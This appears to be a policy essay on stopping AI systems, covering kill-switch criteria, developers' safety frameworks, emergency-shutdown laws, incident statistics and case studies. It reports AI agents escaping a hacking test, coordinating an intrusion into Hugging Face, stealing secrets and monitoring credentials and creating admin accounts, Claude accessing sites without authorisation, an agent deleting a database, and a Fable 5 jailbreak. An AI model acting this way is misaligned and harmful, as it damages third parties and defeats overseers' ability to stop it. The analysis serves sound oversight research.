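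4. At 10:02 the agent asks to shorten the archive's retention period from ten years to one day, which would make the storage service erase it. The gateway refuses again, and the separate program revokes the agent's credentials.
5. At 14:00 the manager returns and sees Tuesday's request. Approving it now has no effect because it has expired. The manager reads the log and decides what to do about the agent first.

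The agent may only have been trying to reduce the storage bill, but the archive is intact either way.

Without the criterion, the gateway lets the first request through, and the archive is deleted on Tuesday morning. Someone who reads the log at noon can still protect the other archives by revoking the agent's credentials.

Without the cutoff, the archive survives only as long as the rules cover everything the agent tries. The people who wrote the rules thought of retention periods, but the agent may find something they missed. Revoking its credentials after two further attempts leaves it little chance to find such a gap. The revocation also protects against routes that bypass the gateway, provided the storage service rejects the old credentials.

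A badly chosen criterion would make the same trigger harmful. If the gateway refused every deletion, even of a single record, the agent might lose its credentials several times a day during ordinary work, and the staff would soon remove the rule.

### Oversight on paper

*Pre-Critical Recursive Cutoff* (2026), by an independent researcher, applies similar reasoning to whole AI systems. It proposes staged infrastructure cutoffs that act before a system's power to modify itself makes human intervention ineffective. A companion framework, LUMINA-30, sets criteria for judging whether people could still refuse before irreversible harm. A reviewer can conclude that effective refusal existed only after confirming that someone had real authority to refuse, that the refusal could come in time, that the system couldn't bypass it, and that records prove this. LUMINA-30 calls escalation beyond the cutoff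 without effective refusal "procedurally invalid".

A person can have formal authority to refuse an AI system's action but no way to enforce the refusal. Jason Lemkin's Replit agent, for example, had instructions to get human approval, but nothing enforced them when it deleted his database.

Timestamps can show whether a refusal came before a deletion, but the thresholds for self-improving AI are weak. *Pre-Critical Recursive Cutoff* proposes "measurable indicators" of self-modification, outside action and integration into infrastructure. Its published summary gives no values for them, so two engineers could put the cutoff in very different places. Anthropic has tried to define a similar threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". LUMINA-30's questions are therefore more useful for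 reviewing an incident than for triggering a stop, and calling a process invalid doesn't halt it.

### Stopping conditions in developers' frameworks

AI companies have their own refusal criteria for building and releasing models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. News reports called this a kill switch. But *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) points out that the agreement had no legal force and defined no thresholds.

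Twelve companies then published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). New laws increasingly refer to these frameworks, so their wording matters more than it did when they were purely voluntary.

Anthropic has changed its stopping condition since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own standard, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Perez also examines Google DeepMind's framework.

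| Document | When the company must refuse | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | It cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Development or deployment |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Its safeguards do not keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low | Training or deployment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker | Development and deployment, as needed |
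| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A model reaches the "High" or "Critical" capability threshold without sufficient safeguards | Deployment at High, and further development at Critical |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Deployment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The remaining risk is unacceptable | Deployment |

Anthropic and OpenAI each assess themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their argument depends heavily on other companies' models being risky anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but have no veto. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the result.

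Anthropic's newer condition is much narrower than its old one. The company explains that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and the world might be less safe, which could well be true. But the new condition depends on what competitors have built and how well they protect it, which is harder to observe than Anthropic's own models. A company in a close race would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. The commitment to delay also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

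In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to halt further development at that threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Perez recounts that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued development.

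Whether that satisfied the condition depends on how OpenAI treats uncertainty. OpenAI states in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible default, and a firm rule requiring it would have settled Astra's status. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company then began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company that can change its refusal criterion when a model approaches the threshold isn't firmly bound by it.

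### Halting a model that is already running

Perez finds that none of the frameworks he examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, provides for halting a model already in operation. Microsoft comes closest. In its standard, it asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long that would take to reach every user. But the standard mentions discontinuing a system only as one option when the system proves unfit for its purpose.

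The finding holds for Anthropic's policy, with a small qualification. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases its commitments don't cover. Pausing deployment could mean withdrawing a model that customers already use. Anthropic is able to do that, since it withdrew two models in June 2026. But the sentence includes no condition or deadline, and it commits the company only to consider a pause.

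OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk of being unable to shut down a model. Under its incident procedure, response teams "mitigate and contain incidents". This might include a shutdown, but the procedure doesn't mention shutdowns or specify when the teams must order one.

Companies may have made other promises outside these frameworks. Perez notes that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they can't judge its risks acceptable. This commitment covers released models, though each signatory again judges the risks itself.

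After the framework Perez examined, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A run without the documentation would stop by default. The company was still working on these rules, which concern training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI can stop a model's output in research within 35 seconds of a command. Work also halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

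These are real cutoffs for running models, and the automatic halt has an observable trigger. They apply before release, when a needless stop mainly wastes the company's own time. After release, one would interrupt customers, which is probably why developers are more willing to promise to delay a model than to withdraw it.

OpenAI's 30-minute procedure for suspicious agents is closer to a usable criterion for a running system because it sets a deadline and specifies what happens when nobody is sure.

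## Who may order a stop

OpenAI can halt suspicious agents within 30 minutes without any law, because they are its own. But a company may miss a danger or prefer to keep a profitable system running while other people bear the risk. The last of the six conditions, that someone uses the cutoff, then depends on who has the authority to order a stop.

Perez divides the problem into four questions: what someone can stop, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to answer for an escalator. The button stops the steps, anyone may press it, seeing a trapped rider is reason enough, and a passer-by can judge that as well as an engineer. They are harder to answer for the payment agent. A supplier who receives the same €18,000 payment four times has good evidence of a fault, but can't revoke the company's bank credential, and nobody at the company has to act on the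 supplier's phone call.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the U.S. government took two leading AI models out of use with an order that was not written for that purpose. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, and both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

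According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary and other senior officials about the finding, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

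At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order was an export control, a rule that limits the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. A U.S. official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

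The letter cited national security but gave no details, and the government has not published it. Anthropic understood the bypass to be the reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models could find them too, that nobody had shown it a harmful result, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new models across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

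Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government may have had information it did not share.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of U.S. organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report serious bypasses promptly. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed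 to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The stop was fast once the government decided on it. A 90-minute deadline would have expired at 6:51 that evening. But Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and the order could not undo what the model had already produced. Restoring public access took 19 days.

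The order was also more precise than any cutoff Anthropic had. It applied to foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too. The new classifier was much more precise because it blocked only one kind of request, but it took about two weeks to arrive, and another measure was needed until then. The government could have let organisations keep their access from the start if Anthropic could verify who their users were, which is roughly how Mythos 5 came back.

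Review was the weakest part of the process. Perez notes that the directive's legal basis is unstated. Anthropic's chief executive argued his case by phone, and the company then negotiated with the department that was keeping its best products offline. The products' eventual return depended on evidence, but nobody had announced beforehand what evidence would be enough. Some of Anthropic's promises may therefore reflect its weak bargaining position more than any technical need.

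### Stop buttons and duties in the EU and Korea

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that hospitals use to triage emergency patients. The supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". That person works for the deployer, the organisation using the system, and the Act gives no public authority the power to press the button.

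Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.

If a hospital notices that its triage system ranks stroke patients too low, it must stop using the system, but every other hospital can keep using it. The national authority can order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and may give it up to 15 working days to comply. The hospital's duty to stop also depends on it noticing the fault. Because the supplier writes the instructions and holds the test results, the hospital may know the least about what is wrong, even though it has to make the decision.

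The EU power closest to the June directive is in Article 93, which lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its general-purpose AI model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 60(3) of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

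This trigger is clear and does not depend on the company's judgement. It would not cover an agent emptying bank accounts, because the harm would be financial. The larger gap is that, under the same article, the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt shutdown measures. A company could therefore receive a binding request to use a shutdown mechanism it had never built, and might argue that this was good cause for not complying. Since any agency head may make the request, no particular agency has to prepare for one.

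### Seven of forty instruments

Few other AI rules go even this far. Of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, seven contain a binding stop requirement.

| Instrument | Who orders or carries out the stop | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | The deployer's own use |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service |
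| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | An investigation finds a breach | The breach, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | The developer, the provider or a state agency | A serious incident | The system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider, or a regulator if the provider will not correct the problem | Illegal content | The content, or the whole service |
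| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider, or a regulator if the provider will not correct a violation | A major security threat, or a violation | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed out the system | A licensee has removed its ability to label AI content | The licensee's right to use it |

Perez looked only at instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including technical standards and developers' own safety frameworks. He counted a provision if it gives someone the power to order the interruption of a system or service, or requires someone to carry out or enable one. He excluded measures that cut off a single user and duties only to report, assess or disclose.

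These choices affect the result. The forty include thirteen U.S. state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. If they counted as one entry, the share with a binding requirement would rise from 17.5% to 25%. Leaving out general laws also makes stopping powers look scarcer than they are. Texas, for instance, must suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an unsafe driverless vehicle, but that rule is in its transport code. The June directive also came from a general law.

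Only the EU Act, Korea's older Act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The California rule concerns missing labels. None of the instruments in force covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on, which is where an authority would need to intervene if the developer could not or would not stop the system.

### Two American bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" covering the model's training, the model itself, and every derivative under the developer's control. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same capability. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether using it could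 disrupt critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 would not have covered copies of a model outside the developer's control. It would have required developers to be able to stop the copies they did control, but let them decide whether to do so. It therefore addressed the first of Perez's questions but hardly the second.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which is before the U.S. Congress, would give the decision to a public official as well. It applies to a company that meets three tests:

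1. The company runs an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices.
2. It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These tests would not cover a start-up with a dangerous model and no sales, or a model that a developer used only internally. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could widen them.

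Besides keeping the ability to cut off users and shut the system down, covered companies would have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
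- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario.

Loss of control means the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

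The general definition, read literally, covers very small events. For example, the agent that kept deleting Summer Yue's emails was arguably pursuing a goal she did not intend. The department must respond proportionately, so it could hardly shut down a model over one user's deleted emails, but it could probably find a covered incident in any large deployment.

The definition is also too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment.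 It would be better for the bill to state that a test ends when the agents escape, so that the department doesn't have to argue the point during an attack.

The bypass of Fable 5 probably would not have qualified either. A person had tricked the model into helping, nobody had died, and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. The government could still have used export controls, which the bill does not restrict.

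### The order and the appeal

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a stop only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary acts through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and does not need a judge's approval. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance and reports to Congress.

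The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The department then has five days to answer, and if it does not, the request fails. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a company could wait a week for the first decision, which comes from the same department that issued the order. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restarting the system, so a company could still be offline after 19 days, as Anthropic was.

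The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, which may be too little to deter the largest companies. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a system takes in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine would cost less than losing the revenue. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

As of late November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its lead sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. After that, he would have to reintroduce it. He would have more influence then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

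### The case for a public power

A company that decides alone whether to stop its system has reason to count only its own losses. Suppose a halt would cost a developer €10 million and its customers €40 million. The harm it might prevent would cost €1 billion, of which the developer would pay €50 million in compensation. By the earlier cost formula, the developer gains from halting only if the probability of harm exceeds 10 / (10 + 50), or 17%. When everyone's losses count, the threshold is 50 / (50 + 1,000), or 4.8%. If the probability is 10%, the developer has a financial reason to continue when it ought to stop.

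A public authority can also compel several companies to act together. An agent's model, tools and servers often belong to different firms, so one firm may not be able to stop it alone. Perez compares this with the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but only as volunteers. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

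Supporters of the bill, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, add that no current law guarantees that a company can switch off its own model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The June case is probably the best argument for the bill. The government stopped two models without a law designed for the purpose, so refusing to pass one would not keep it from trying again, whereas a statute could at least define what the government has to prove.

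### The case against it

Officials can misjudge the danger, and their incentives may be as skewed as a company's. People blame an official for a disaster but rarely for a needless halt. If an official in the example counted only a tenth of the loss from a halt, the threshold would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%, and the official would stop many systems that should keep running. The June order may have been such an error. It took a service away from hundreds of millions of people over a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new.

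A government could also use the power to punish a company that criticised it or to help a favoured competitor. The loss-of-control definition is loose enough to use as a pretext. The government published neither the June directive nor its findings, so outsiders can't check whether politics played a part.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bill is fairly clear about who can give the order but much less clear about what the order would shut off, because it covers the company that runs the model and not the data centres or tool gateways that an agent also depends on. An order to stop a model's output would not stop payments that an agent had already queued.

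The reporting duty may also discourage a company from looking hard for incidents, because it would have to report them to the department that could shut it down over them.

### Limits on an emergency order

Perez supports giving a public authority the power to order a stop, but only to avert serious, imminent harm. The order would have to name the activity to stop, limit the disruption to other users and give reasons. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. It would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. Those affected would get a prompt review.

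The expiry date looks like the most valuable of these limits. If the June order had lapsed after three days, the government would have had to produce its evidence by 15 June or let the models return. Unlike a required court hearing beforehand, an expiry date also doesn't delay the first stop.

Perez would also widen the power by letting orders apply to computing providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests. This answers the objection about unclear targets, but it gives a government more power to abuse, so it makes sense only together with the limits.

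Anthropic proposes a common scale for judging bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given both sides more definite criteria to argue over, but the companies that write it can also set it in their own favour.

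Perez proposes giving outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models and contest a developer's findings. He also wants deployers to report serious incidents to the supplier and the authority at the same time, whereas the EU Act has them tell the supplier first. Both changes would make an authority less dependent on information from the company it may have to stop.

### Sharing the keys

Dividing the power to order a stop among several bodies would guard against its abuse or theft. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence for his locked chips. The number of signatures required would then determine who can order a stop.

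Suppose a regulator, a court, an independent auditor, an industry body and a foreign government each hold one key. If all five must sign the licence that keeps the chips running, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, and an accident that prevents one from signing could also stop them. If each holder is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one signature will be missing 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of the time. If any three signatures are enough, unreachable holders block a licence only about once in 860 attempts. It then takes three refusals to stop the chips and three stolen keys to forge a licence.

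Ordinarily, a system runs until the holders sign an order to stop it, so requiring more signatures makes a shutdown harder. A rule that "several parties must agree" could therefore make a shutdown easier or harder, depending on whether they must agree to run the system or to halt it.

The holders also have to be independent in practice. Five departments of one government would offer little protection, because its leader could instruct them all. But three independent bodies may need days to agree, which is too slow for an attack in progress. For systems that are online, one solution is to let any holder order a 24-hour pause and require three to extend it. A holder who acted from political motives could then take a model offline for a day. The rules would have to forbid a second pause on the same evidence, so that repeated pauses couldn't keep the model offline for longer.

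## What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez found that in most cases of AI harm recorded in the AI Incident Database, nobody ordered a stop and nothing stopped the system automatically. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms.

Perez used the database as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Each model independently read up to eight reports per incident and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped.

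Perez fixed these questions before the coding began. He wrote the rules for settling disagreements after seeing how the models disagreed on 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set. He decided some cases himself. Where nothing else settled a case, he chose the answer worse for his own argument.

AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
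|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, usually by the company responsible | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| An infrastructure-level stop by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| An automatic technical stop inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

The automatic stop, the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, was the rarest. But these categories are based mostly on who made the decision rather than on what they switched off. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was producing racist messages. That was a cutoff under the definition used here, but Perez counts it as a private decision, so the figure of 34 understates how often people used cutoffs.

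The 241 stops also didn't necessarily prevent the harm. One is Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a test car killed a pedestrian. Under Perez's rules, a withdrawal after a completed harm doesn't count as a stop, and he excluded the case of a shopping mall that put away its security robots days after one ran into a child. It is hard to see why he treated the two cases differently.

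### What was missing

Perez's scale for whether someone could have stopped the system has four levels: a stop was available and used, available but not used, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. No incident fell into the last group. No stop was used in 972 incidents. A stop was available in 340 of these and possible but absent in the other 632. In 126 of those 632, the technology was missing. In the other 506, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to make someone else use it.

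By this count, the technical means existed in 846 of the 972 cases (87%), but the sixth condition, that someone with authority uses the cutoff, was not met. Perez cites COMPAS, a program that U.S. courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it.

The pattern reverses for agents. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop for an agent was possible but absent, the missing element was technology. Speed probably explains the difference. A biased scoring program does its harm over years, so a person with authority could switch it off at any time. A car can kill someone within seconds, so only an automatic stop would help, and it would first have to detect the danger. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake before driving under a white trailer, which its cameras hadn't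 distinguished from the bright sky.

Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another kind of system. The database has 120 incidents with agents, of which 38 ended in a stop and 82 were not stopped. The 35 cases are a minority of those 82. In the other 47, a stop was available and nobody used it. Missing technology is therefore a smaller part of the problem with agents than the 30 out of 35 suggests.

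Perez found only two systems that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempt to correct it.

### How far to trust the figures

The database is missing most cases in which a cutoff prevented harm, because newspapers usually have nothing to report when, for example, a gateway blocks a fraudulent payment. The 80% is therefore a share of publicly reported harms, and cutoffs could fail much less often.

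The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez's instructions classify deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content on online platforms as a legal gap, because he thinks the main problem is that nobody has a duty to remove it. He acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such content before publication, so a reader could call many of these gaps technical. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

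The models also disagreed often. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but since most incidents had no stop, they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

(0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.46.

In 60% of cases, the models agreed on whether a stop was possible. Kappa was only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

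The overall result is still fairly robust, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop. The result for agents is weaker because the models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was and Perez had not planned that comparison in advance.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, after the database snapshot was taken, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck began to search for answers outside the test environment.

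OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe several warnings the company had before the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account.

| Date | What people detected | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and gaining internet access it should not have had | The July response leaders did not know the significance of the messages |
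| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had crashed, and staff found signs of an intruder with administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | Nothing new | OpenAI restarted the tests |
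| About 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It closed the way in, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity, which staff then linked to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and cut most of the research environment's network access |

The cutoff of 5 July worked at first, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But OpenAI restarted the tests before the people leading the response understood that the agents were working together. OpenAI had repaired the weakness it had found, but the agents still had the same unsolved tasks and soon found another. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

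Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the company's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face did not need to identify the attacker to end the intrusion, because it could close its own systems.

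By then the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could disable the stolen credentials by replacing them, but it couldn't recall the copied code. The agents had also proposed a change to a private repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software, so the stop probably came in time to protect its users.

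Hugging Face's cutoffs left the agents running at OpenAI, where they then attacked OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and at 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

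Later on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. This was four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and a week after the last recorded action against it. OpenAI did not find and shut down the last running version of the models involved until 29 July, even though all of them were on its own computers.

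METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. According to Perez, they counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which joined the attack. METR found no evidence that any agent had tried to warn a person, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case. A company therefore can't rely on one agent to report another.

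OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so catching the same behaviour again is an easy test. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for suspicious agents directly addresses that problem, and the company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert.

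When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will accept such requests.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic discovered that a network barrier it had relied on was missing. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the open internet.

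The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 records of test runs. After finding it in August, the company searched about 481 million records and found no further case of similar or greater severity. Such searches can reveal a missing barrier only after the agent has acted. A routine attempt to reach the internet from inside the test environment would have revealed the fault before the test began.

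Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server and accessed data that website owners had restricted. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the impact minimal.

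Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This network cutoff should prevent similar actions during tests if Anthropic has configured it correctly. It does not cover ordinary internal use of Claude, where some of the unintended actions may also have occurred. It probably makes the tests less realistic, since most customers' agents have web access.

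Anthropic also has a more selective cutoff. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This stops an agent early enough only if the classifier detects the attempt.

### The six conditions in the two cases

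| Condition | OpenAI's agents | Claude's actions on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can recognise the irreversible step | In principle, since copying private data is clearly irreversible, but staff did not foresee the break-in | Yes for a form, which a gateway could hold before submission |
| The stop arrives in time | Too late for the copied code, but before any altered code reached a release | Too late for the form that Claude submitted |
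| It covers every path | No. Agents found another route after 5 July, and Hugging Face could not stop them at their source | Only for internal evaluations |
| The system cannot defeat it | No. Agents gained administrator access and monitoring credentials | Depends on correct configuration, which had failed in earlier tests |
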